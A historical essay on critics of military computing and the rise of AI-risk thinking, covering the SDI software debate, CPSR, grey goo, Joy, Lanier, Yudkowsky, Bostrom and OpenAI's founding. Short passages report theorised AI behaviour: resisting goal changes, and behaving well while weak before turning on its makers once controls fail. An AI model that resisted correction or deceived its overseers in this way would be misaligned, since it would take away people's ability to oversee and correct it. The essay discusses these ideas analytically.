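- Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle.
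- It would run on a network under attack, and nobody could predict which parts would survive.
- It would have to finish its calculations by fixed deadlines, but its designers could not work out the heaviest load in advance.
- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.
- It would be larger than any earlier software, and its sensors and weapons would keep changing.

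Engineers can design a system to keep working when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions.

Parnas also considered whether better programming methods, correctness proofs or AI could rescue the project. Since 1977 he had been rebuilding a Navy program with the best academic methods. The Navy had expected this to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not remove them, and they worked best for people who had built similar systems before, which nobody had done for missile defence. Correctness proofs needed an exact specification, which SDI could not supply, and the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500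 lines. AI programs of the time often followed rules that researchers had collected from human experts. Parnas trusted these programs even less than ordinary ones because nobody could tell when they would fail, and he doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident the software would work. This is weaker than claiming it would fail, but it was enough for his argument, because a country could not give up its other defences for a shield it had no grounds to trust.

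His last essay was more political than his preface suggested. Some people had told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to go on because it might fund good research. He asked whether that was honest, though he said he was no expert on moral questions. He also wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that the officials in charge of military research funding did not understand what they were buying. Working software would not have answered these complaints, because they were about who decides and who gains.

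### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of unpublished drafts from July 1985, he argued that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Physicists had not yet chosen SDI's sensors and weapons, so nobody knew what its software would have to do, and the usual estimate of ten million instructions was no better or worse than any other. He wrote that programmers could test the system in simulations more demanding than a real attack, and prove parts of it correct. He pointed to AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching, which was about as long as the estimate for SDI and had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He added that a defence does not need to be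 perfect to deter an attack.

In December he drafted *Statement on SDI* (1985), which accused his colleagues of "wishful thinking". He argued that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware, so there was room to spend more on software if SDI needed it. He admitted that some of his impressions came from reading newspapers, and he listed the figures someone would have to collect to settle the matter.

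The two men also clashed on electronic bulletin boards, in messages that Neumann (1985) reprinted in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. McCarthy suspected that the critics automatically opposed American defence policy and then looked for arguments. He also said that he did not know the literature on software engineering. Parnas accused him of criticising a paper he had not read. Parnas had claimed that nobody could know they had succeeded in writing and debugging the program, which he called a "much weaker and safer" claim than saying that nobody could do it.

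This answers most of McCarthy's case. Even if no law rules out reliable software, people still need a reason to rely on a particular program. A simulated attack, however demanding, includes only what its designers thought of. The AT&T comparison is also weaker than it looks, because telephone engineers could repair faults after the system went live, and the system was not under missile attack.

McCarthy's point about deterrence is harder to dismiss. Parnas was judging Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but a general who only wanted Soviet planners to be less sure of success could accept many software errors.

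Peter Karp, another contributor to the bulletin board, defended CPSR while conceding that theory did not settle the question. He thought the public should ask people who had built complex systems how likely this one was to work, which was reasonable but made the dispute depend on whose experience counted. The historian Rebecca Slayton, in *Speaking as scientists*, compared the dispute with the parallel debate among physicists, who described missile defence as a set of simple systems subject to natural laws and reached a measure of agreement. Computer professionals had to discuss complex systems and how people produce them, and they remained split between theory and practice. McCarthy wanted to see a principle that ruled the software out, while Parnas relied largely on what happened when people tried to build such things. A reliability argument is supposed to be independent of politics, but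 that requires agreement among experts, which this one could not produce.

### The scientists who used both arguments

Other scientists made both technical and political arguments. Late in 1985 eight members of Berkeley's computer science division, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. Their *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise". They thought no system could protect the whole population in the foreseeable future, and a more limited one would speed up the arms race by encouraging both sides to build more missiles and defences. This addressed McCarthy's point about deterrence, because the signatories opposed even a partly successful system.

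A national pledge, organised largely by physicists, combined the same arguments. The version published by the American Physical Society calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". It also says that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a programme seeking prestige in order to win money from Congress. The signatories therefore treated their labour and reputation as a kind of power they could withhold.

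By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed on to the boycott of SDI. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The Pentagon's chief scientist for SDI replied that most of them worked in fields unrelated to the project. His office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of the year and could pay for only a tenth of them. The boycott evidently could not leave SDI short of researchers, but its organisers still hoped to influence Congress.

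In June 1986, scientists from industrial and government laboratories sent *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* to correct the impression that almost all scientists at such laboratories supported SDI. One of its sponsors was Ken Thompson of AT&T's Bell Labs, co-author of the Unix operating system.

As a political commitment, the pledge could divide people who agreed about the weapon. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but his article *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* urged extreme caution about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. The technical case avoided this conflict because a scientist could agree with Parnas about the software without telling anyone else what to work on.

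### What if the system works?

The obvious reply to a reliability argument is to build a more reliable system. Martin Moore, who had written software for destroying stray missiles at Cape Canaveral, made this reply in Neumann's forum. Nobody could fully test his system either without blowing up a missile on purpose, but he considered the remaining risk acceptable. Moore thanked Parnas for drawing attention to the problem and said software engineers now had to solve it. He expected that sooner or later some system would have life-and-death authority over the whole planet, and said that if the best engineers refused to work on it, second-rate ones would.

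Officials can also lower the standard. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who visited the SDI panel in August 1985, about six weeks after Parnas left it, found that its members took Parnas's criticisms seriously. They accepted that present methods could not produce the software in the original plan, but they hoped to change the problem into one they could solve, and they were willing to vary how reliable the system had to be. One suggestion was that the system did not have to work if the Soviet Union believed that it might. Horning feared that reliability would suffer most, because unreliability is hard to see before a system goes into use.

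Smith's argument still applies once a system passes its tests, when a critic who has objected only to unreliability has little left to say. He said that people should be as uneasy about a person who had only seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe as about a computer in the same position, since both would be reasoning from a partial model. He proposed using arms treaties to slow the weapons down, a political remedy that better software would not make unnecessary.

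The argument also left out people harmed by computers that worked properly. Many of the workers who made Silicon Valley's chips in the 1970s and 1980s were immigrant women who handled toxic chemicals for employers that fired union organisers. CPSR's members were mostly professionals with secure jobs, and Finn and DuPont think this limited their idea of responsible computing. Wiener had written to a union, but CPSR's early public work was about weapons. It later set up a group on computers in the workplace and campaigned alongside unions and environmentalists over a chip-making consortium that the Pentagon helped fund.

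Arguments about reliability could still be useful outside the Cold War. In a 1988 report, CPSR criticised the FBI's national crime database as a threat to privacy and as likely to produce false matches, using a technical objection to support a political one. The FBI then dropped a plan to use the database to track people who had not been charged with a crime, and publicly credited the report. Reliability came up again in 2026, in the dispute over military use of Anthropic's AI model Claude.

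### CPSR after 1989

Nobody built the shield that Reagan had described, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his articles from the time, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. The Soviet threat faded first. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of catastrophe, from six minutes to midnight to ten in 1990 and seventeen in 1991. CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100, in 21 chapters, in 1988–89, then fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995, even as computers became more important to almost everyone.

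The end of the Cold War was only part of the reason. Foundation grants had dried up, and by 1989 CPSR risked being unable to pay its staff. Gary Chapman, its executive director for six years, left, and the group could not afford to replace him immediately. Many founders became less active. Members had also disagreed about the group's purpose since at least 1983, when one complained that it was drifting away from the issue of nuclear weapons. Jeff Johnson, a board member, argued in 1991 that the military still depended on computers and that CPSR should revive its work on reliability, but by then its new funding was for other work.

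That money came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune with the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, founded it in 1990 with the libertarian programmer John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Secret Service raids on suspected hackers had alarmed Kapor and Barlow, who saw them as an attack on liberty. One of the EFF's first acts was to give CPSR $275,000, with help from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor. It was CPSR's largest gift so far, and CPSR could spend it only on civil liberties online.

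CPSR had published articles on civil liberties since the mid-1980s, at first because its newsletter needed more varied material. After the grant, civil liberties became the main subject. The autumn 1990 newsletter hardly mentioned the old topics and printed a long essay by Barlow alongside the EFF's mission statement. Winograd objected that lawyers were now producing most of the work, using legal and social arguments about which computer professionals had no special knowledge. He suggested dividing CPSR into a civil liberties group and a left-wing community of computer professionals. Ornstein also doubted that members' expertise qualified them to comment. Both objections followed from the founders' decision to speak as experts on what computers could not do, since most questions about free speech and police searches did not call for that expertise.

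The new work was a power critique, mainly of the government. The EFF's founders wanted to protect a growing network from officials, while CPSR had begun by trying to keep computers out of decisions about war. Finn and DuPont argue that the shift made it harder for CPSR to challenge the computer industry's growing wealth and power. This is broadly true, but CPSR did criticise a database of American households that Kapor's old company had developed with the credit agency Equifax. It also pressed the Clinton administration to make the planned national data network serve more than commerce.

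The EFF's money had run out by 1994. That year CPSR helped set up the Electronic Privacy Information Center under Marc Rotenberg, who had run CPSR's Washington office and proved an effective lobbyist. CPSR continued with fewer and fewer members until 2013. It used its closing notice, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, to give its last Wiener award to Chapman, who had died in 2010, and to say that its original worries about AI in battle were probably still relevant.

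## How did Silicon Valley's futurists come to fear runaway technology, and who objected?

While CPSR's founders worried that machines would fail, Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT, worried that they would work too well. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described nanotechnology as a way of building things atom by atom, using "assemblers", machines far smaller than a living cell. One assembler could build another, so a handful could soon become trillions. Drexler expected them to make almost everything cheap and to cure most diseases.

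He also feared that artificial bacteria tougher than real ones might escape, spread on the wind and consume other life within days. People who followed nanotechnology called this the "grey goo problem". In a paper hosted by the Foresight Institute, Robert Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment.

The same chapter of *Engines of Creation* contains a power critique. Drexler wrote that governments had always needed people as workers, yet some had still killed millions of their own citizens. He argued that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would not need most of its people and could discard them.

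Drexler rejected a ban on the research because a country that stopped would leave the technology to others. He wanted democracies to develop it first, preferably together, and then to build "active shields", a kind of immune system against hostile replicators. This plan might protect people from accidents and foreign dictators, but it relied on the leading democracies staying democratic when they too no longer needed their people.

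In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare society for such technologies. Mitch Kapor, whose Electronic Frontier Foundation had rescued CPSR's finances, paid for two offshoots in 1991, one for research on molecular manufacturing and one for constitutional questions.

The Extropians were more optimistic. Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in philosophy at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Its members hoped to live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and most were libertarians who feared that governments would ban the means of doing so. Several people who later wrote about the dangers of AI met on the list, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023 critics grouped Extropianism with related movements under the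 label TESCREAL.

### The critique from London

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), by two academics at the University of Westminster, attacked the politics behind this optimism. It described a new faith that combined cybernetics, free-market economics and hippie libertarianism, and counted the "Extropian cult" as part of it. Former radicals and businessmen could share this faith only because both believed that technology determined the future, which would leave little point in arguing about politics.

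The believers expected two incompatible futures. Some thought computer networks would replace big business and government with direct democracy and a free exchange of information, while others thought the networks would turn everyone into an independent trader. Barbrook and Cameron thought both groups overlooked who had paid for the technology. Public money had built California's irrigation, roads and universities, and defence contracts had supported its electronics firms. When Japanese companies threatened the American chip industry, its libertarian executives joined a state-sponsored cartel.

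Barbrook and Cameron also compared rich Californians' dependence on poorly paid immigrants to Thomas Jefferson's dependence on slaves. Jefferson, a hero of the network libertarians, had installed a dumb waiter that limited his contact with his slaves. Barbrook and Cameron thought the search for artificial intelligence expressed a wish for a slave who would never rebel, and that the wish was futile because people would still have to build and maintain the machines. As an alternative they offered Minitel, the French computer network. The state telephone company had given away terminals until there were enough users for private services to make money.

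Their evidence on state funding was strong, but they claimed too much about party politics. They called the high-tech industries "an integral part" of a racist Republican coalition, and their main evidence was *Wired* magazine's praise for the Republican leader Newt Gingrich. Yet they also counted President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, among the ideology's converts.

In a version of the essay that Lovink (1995) posted to the nettime mailing list, Barbrook and Cameron suggested that the faith had spread because people listen to anyone with a simple explanation at a time of deep social change. Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed the two as "looney lefties", according to the publisher's summary of a later reissue, *The Internet Revolution*. But Barbrook described mixed feelings about California when Schneider (2023) interviewed him in *Polemic Becomes Canon*. In 1995, he and Cameron thought of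 AI as a way to get labour without paying people or answering to them, and did not discuss whether machines might escape control.

### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Five years later, *Wired*, which Barbrook and Cameron had called the monthly bible of this class, published the best-known warning about runaway technology, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computers because he was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy began to worry that the technology Kurzweil predicted might arrive but lead to a worse outcome than Kurzweil expected.

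Joy's first premise was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics all produce things that can copy themselves, so the damage could keep spreading in a way that a bomb's explosion does not. His second was that the new technologies would need only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information. A small group, or one person, could then cause mass death by accident or on purpose. Companies were also developing these technologies under competitive pressure, and there was no profit in publicizing the dangers.

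He also distrusted defences. He thought Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and he compared it with Reagan's missile shield. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and even stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would verify this, and scientists would swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

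Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty banning them. It is a poor precedent because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Joy accepted that verification would be difficult. Inspectors would have to enter companies and computer networks on a scale never tried before, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

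In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil shared Joy's concerns about self-replication but rejected relinquishment. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban, and that the work would continue underground. He rejected a safety measure partly because he feared concentrated power, an objection that returned in later disputes over AI law.

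Joy also found a power critique in Kurzweil's own book, in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make the decisions, they may come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. If people keep control, "a tiny elite" will hold it and will no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else, or keep them comfortable but unfree, like domestic animals.

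This elite resembles Drexler's state without workers. Joy condemned Kaczynski but saw some merit in the passage, which he said described "unintended consequences". That phrase fits people gradually becoming dependent on machines, but not an elite deciding to get rid of everyone else. Joy mentioned that genetic engineering might divide humanity into unequal species, but said his main concern was narrower: the power to create a plague.

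### Lanier's fear of the very rich

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, most feared the division that Joy had passed over. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called his colleagues' prevailing outlook "cybernetic totalism" and listed six of its beliefs. The first two were that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. The others were that subjective experience does not matter, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, that faster hardware will improve every aspect of computing, and that computers will soon take control of life and matter.

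His practical objection was to the fifth belief. Hardware was getting exponentially faster, but software was not getting much better. Ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and now a far faster one took all night, because there was more data and disk speed had not kept up with disk capacity. Large programs also broke easily and were hard to change. He saw no reason to think such software would suddenly begin to redesign itself.

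Joy and Lanier both thought software was unreliable, but they drew opposite conclusions. Joy had spent his career trying to make it dependable, and he expected engineers to make terrible mistakes with more powerful machines. Lanier thought bad software would keep the most powerful machines from arriving soon. He called bad software the "best insurance" for the long-term survival of the species, since it would also make cheap biological weapons harder to design.

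But it would do nothing to prevent inequality. Computers already let people make fortunes in months instead of decades. If medicine came to depend on complicated software, near-immortality would be possible but so expensive that only the richest could buy it. Lanier feared that by mid-century the rich and everyone else might hardly be recognisable as the same species.

He also objected to the idea that technology acts by itself, writing, "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." One of his examples was credit scoring. People borrowed money they did not need because a crude program would then rate them more highly. In his view, they were making themselves stupid so that the program would seem smart. Critics of OpenAI made a similar complaint in 2026 about the word "rogue".

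Lanier's forecast about software now looks wrong, since AI systems write a good deal of it. This removes his reason for thinking that runaway machines are unlikely, and perhaps also his reason for thinking that near-immortality would be expensive. His more general argument still holds, because the owners of a productive technology can get far ahead of everyone else whether its software is good or bad.

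Lanier's essay got a mixed reception among the people it attacked. On the Extropian list, Fabulich (2000) called it "a fantastically good piece of work". Sandberg (2000) was less impressed overall, but admitted that a lot of writing about the technological future was badly thought out, including some of his own. Kurzweil, replying in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, accepted at least one of the essay's six objections, the one about subjective experience. By 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, Lanier was blaming the same view of people and computers for how companies had commercialised the internet.

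### Could society apply the brakes?

John Seely Brown directed Xerox PARC, where CPSR had begun, and Paul Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict where a technology will lead by looking at the technology alone.

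They used nuclear power as their main example. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small reactor in every home, while pessimists expected apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, worried scientists and treaties slowed nuclear development "to a crawl". Genetic engineering had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted modified foods and the seed company Monsanto suspended its work on sterile seeds.

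Brown and Duguid also thought Joy had skipped several difficult steps. Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked with them at PARC and simulated devices made of molecules, but no one had a detailed plan for building such a device. Brown and Duguid also argued that robots could not learn in any significant way and would therefore lack common sense for a long time. Advances in machine learning have since made that claim outdated, but not their general warning against treating a first step as proof that the rest will be easy.

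Brown and Duguid disagreed with Joy about whether society could restrain dangerous technologies in time. Nuclear power stations are large, expensive and few, so protesters can find them and regulators can close them. Joy worried about things that a few people might make unnoticed. Some of the restraints on nuclear power also came after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but society might not get a second chance after a replicator escaped. Nuclear weapons were a bad example for Brown and Duguid, because treaties had limited their spread without preventing an arms race.

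They thought society needed warnings to correct itself, and compared Joy with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings, they said, had helped to prevent the outcomes they predicted. In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-replication posed a profound challenge. They mainly complained that Joy had thought much more about raising the alarm than about how to respond. But the institutions they relied on could lose their power to respond if wealth and control gathered in too few hands, as Lanier feared they would.

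### Nanotechnology after Joy

Joy's article made grey goo famous just as governments were beginning to spend heavily on nanotechnology. In 2000, Foresight published voluntary guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the natural environment. The guidelines cited the NIH's rules on gene-splicing as an example of self-regulation.

The ETC Group (Erosion, Technology and Concentration), a Canadian campaign organisation, made a different argument. Under an earlier name, it had led the campaign against sterile seeds, one of the social brakes Brown and Duguid had mentioned. *The Big Down* (2003) took runaway replication seriously, particularly if companies combined nanotechnology with living organisms, but also argued that a few companies could use patents to control basic manufacturing methods across many industries. The group called for a moratorium on the commercial production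 of new nanomaterials, and for an international body to assess new technologies before companies sold them.

British newspapers reported that the group's work had alarmed Prince Charles, and many of them focused on grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the expression. The more immediate hazard was that tiny particles might be toxic, and in 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering advised keeping them out of the environment until scientists knew more. Concerns about patents and corporate control led to no comparable precaution. Similarly, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had won rules on laboratory hazards in the 1970s but no say over ownership.

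Chemists objected to the idea of grey goo on different grounds. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible because a machine could not pick up and place individual atoms in the way Drexler imagined. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children".

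Drexler revised his own warning in 2004. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with lead author Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that factories could use molecular machines without releasing them. The machines could be fixed in place, depend on prepared chemicals and be unable to evolve, and none would need to copy itself. That year, Freitas and Merkle argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that engineers could confine even self-replicating machines to an artificial environment.

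Phoenix and Drexler still wanted governments to prohibit dangerous replicators, but they thought deliberate abuse was the more serious problem. Grey goo would be hard to build and offer its maker little benefit, while weapons would be easier to make and would attract investment. They therefore treated the danger mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control.

*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, said that talk of runaway machines had "long hampered rational public debate". According to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, Kurzweil thought that the move away from replicators was largely political, and that people would still need them as a defence against hostile ones. Safety and politics may both explain the move, since a safer design is a good reason to change one's mind and the field also had a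 clear interest in getting rid of its most frightening idea.

Phoenix and Drexler had come closer to the power critique but did not agree with the ETC Group. They worried about who might build weapons and how states would compete. The ETC Group also objected to a few companies owning the means of making almost everything, even if nobody built a weapon.

### The Singularity Institute

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the Singularity. The reasoning went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same.

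Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had joined the Extropian list as a teenager, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI) in 2000, when he was twenty. At first he wanted to bring about the Singularity as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. He soon abandoned that assumption, and the institute began working on how to make such a mind "friendly".

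Unlike grey goo, which was dangerous because there would be so much of it, the danger Yudkowsky described required only one machine. He argued that an AI that improved itself quickly could outpace everyone else. Its intelligence would not give it good goals, and if its goals were bad, it would have a reason to stop people from changing them. The outcome would therefore depend on what its makers had built into it at the start.

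This put control of the machine ahead of ownership, since an owner who could not control it would gain nothing from it. Yudkowsky did consider what goals its makers should be allowed to give it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. The programmers would not impose their own values, partly because humanity's future was not theirs to take and partly because doing so would give people a reason to fight over who wrote the program.

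He also considered letting one outsider see the predicted result and veto it, but not change it. Even so, a few programmers would choose the procedure for everyone, including the rules for deciding which wishes counted as agreement. People outside the project would have to trust that the programmers had given up their power.

Hanson questioned whether one project could get so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, he argued that technical progress usually comes from many small improvements, which firms copy and trade. In that case, growth would spread across the economy, and no small team would suddenly gain control of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a few insights into intelligence might be worth far more than the improvements of ordinary industry. If Hanson was right, the outcome would depend less on the design of the first system and more on laws, markets and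 the distribution of property.

### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself effectively enough.

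Bostrom thought a singleton could reduce structural risk by ending arms races and solving other problems caused by rivals acting in their own interest. However, nobody outside a bad singleton could challenge it, and it might last indefinitely. *Existential Risks* (2002) had already included a repressive global regime in its list. The singleton was an odd idea to come from a former contributor to a mailing list known for its distrust of central authority.

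In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described two ways a superintelligence might end up with the wrong purpose. Its creators could deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in specifying its goals. His example of such a mistake, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, became much more famous than his point about selfish creators.

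*Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide readership, including OpenAI's founders. Bostrom argued that a project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely, if its AI improved fast enough. A project with such an advantage need not use it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to take over the world, and proposed international control instead. Bostrom thought that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it would not have to persuade generals or voters.

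The book separates the problem of getting developers to do what their sponsor wants from that of getting a superintelligence to do what the developers want. Bostrom considered the first problem familiar, because organisations already have ways to supervise and check their staff. The second was new, and he called it "the control problem". He examined methods such as confining the system, limiting its abilities and shaping its motives, and found weaknesses in all of them. For instance, a system might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it.

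This division leaves out the relation between the sponsor and everybody else. Bostrom addressed it near the end of the book with his common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He favoured early collaboration between projects, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. He also suggested that a company could promise to distribute any profits above an enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year, to everyone. The promise would cost little while such profits seemed unlikely, and the gains might be so large that even a small share would make people rich.

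Bostrom proposed the principle for developers to adopt, but a promise a company makes when it has little to give up may be hard to enforce once it is extremely powerful. Courts or governments might be too weak to hold the winner of such a race to it. Even if the company shared its profits, it would still control the system.

Much of the money for this work came from people who had made fortunes in computing. The entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for most of the Singularity Institute's early work. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, gave it more than $1 million over several years from 2006, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, became another major donor. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, who had become rich by writing and consulting on information technology. Research on who should control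 extremely powerful technology therefore depended on a few wealthy people in the technology industry, though the donations do not show that the donors dictated the arguments.

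## Was OpenAI founded to prevent an accident or a monopoly?

Some of the wealthy people who funded this research also invested in companies trying to build AGI. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, invested in DeepMind, a London firm. Two of its founders had met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk later said he had argued about the dangers of AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, and that Page had called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines.

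In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. They feared both that AI would be unsafe and that Google would control it. Many of their messages became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and a LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects them. The two sides released the messages to support their competing accounts of who had wanted a for-profit company and when, so the messages deal much more with control than with safety research.

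### What the founders wrote

Altman warned on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he told Musk that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project" that would give the technology to the world through a non-profit. He also promised to "aggressively support all regulation", years before critics accused OpenAI of wanting rules that favoured large companies.

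In June Altman described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. He regarded breaking Google's lead as a safety measure in itself. But the plan required his own laboratory to take the lead instead, and its proposed governance was not very democratic. When it was unclear what would be good for the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By November Altman was proposing a more conventional board, which would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

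When Musk and Altman drafted the opening of their public announcement that December, both wrote that power over AI should not be concentrated, and neither mentioned accidents. This is weak evidence of what they feared most, because Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers, many of whom thought talk of catastrophe was far-fetched.

Musk wrote privately in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he did not say how he knew it held this philosophy. DeepMind's founders also worried about safety, and had reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. Musk's objection therefore had more to do with who would control the resulting AI than with how carefully each laboratory worked.

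A laboratory that mainly feared a monopoly would publish its research, while one that mainly feared an accident might keep it secret. In January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk an essay arguing that OpenAI's openness could be dangerous. In Sutskever's summary of the problem, if AI suddenly improved very fast, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publication would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and that sharing everything in the meantime would help with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

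### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever thought that progress depended on running very large experiments quickly, which university laboratories could no longer afford. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI's leaders now wanted the kind of advantage they had set out to keep from Google. The money for the hardware would have to come from investors, so they discussed turning OpenAI into a company or adding one to it.

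Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI.

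On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that he had feared one under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. They argued that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

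In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They said they could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and that they had been unable to trust his judgement fully. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of making money keep them from pressing the question of control.

Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. They agreed to remain a non-profit for the time being. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund it by selling self-driving cars. The others rejected the plan, and Musk left the board in February.

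### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, addressed both fears. It committed the organisation to avoiding uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also warned that a race to AGI might leave no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

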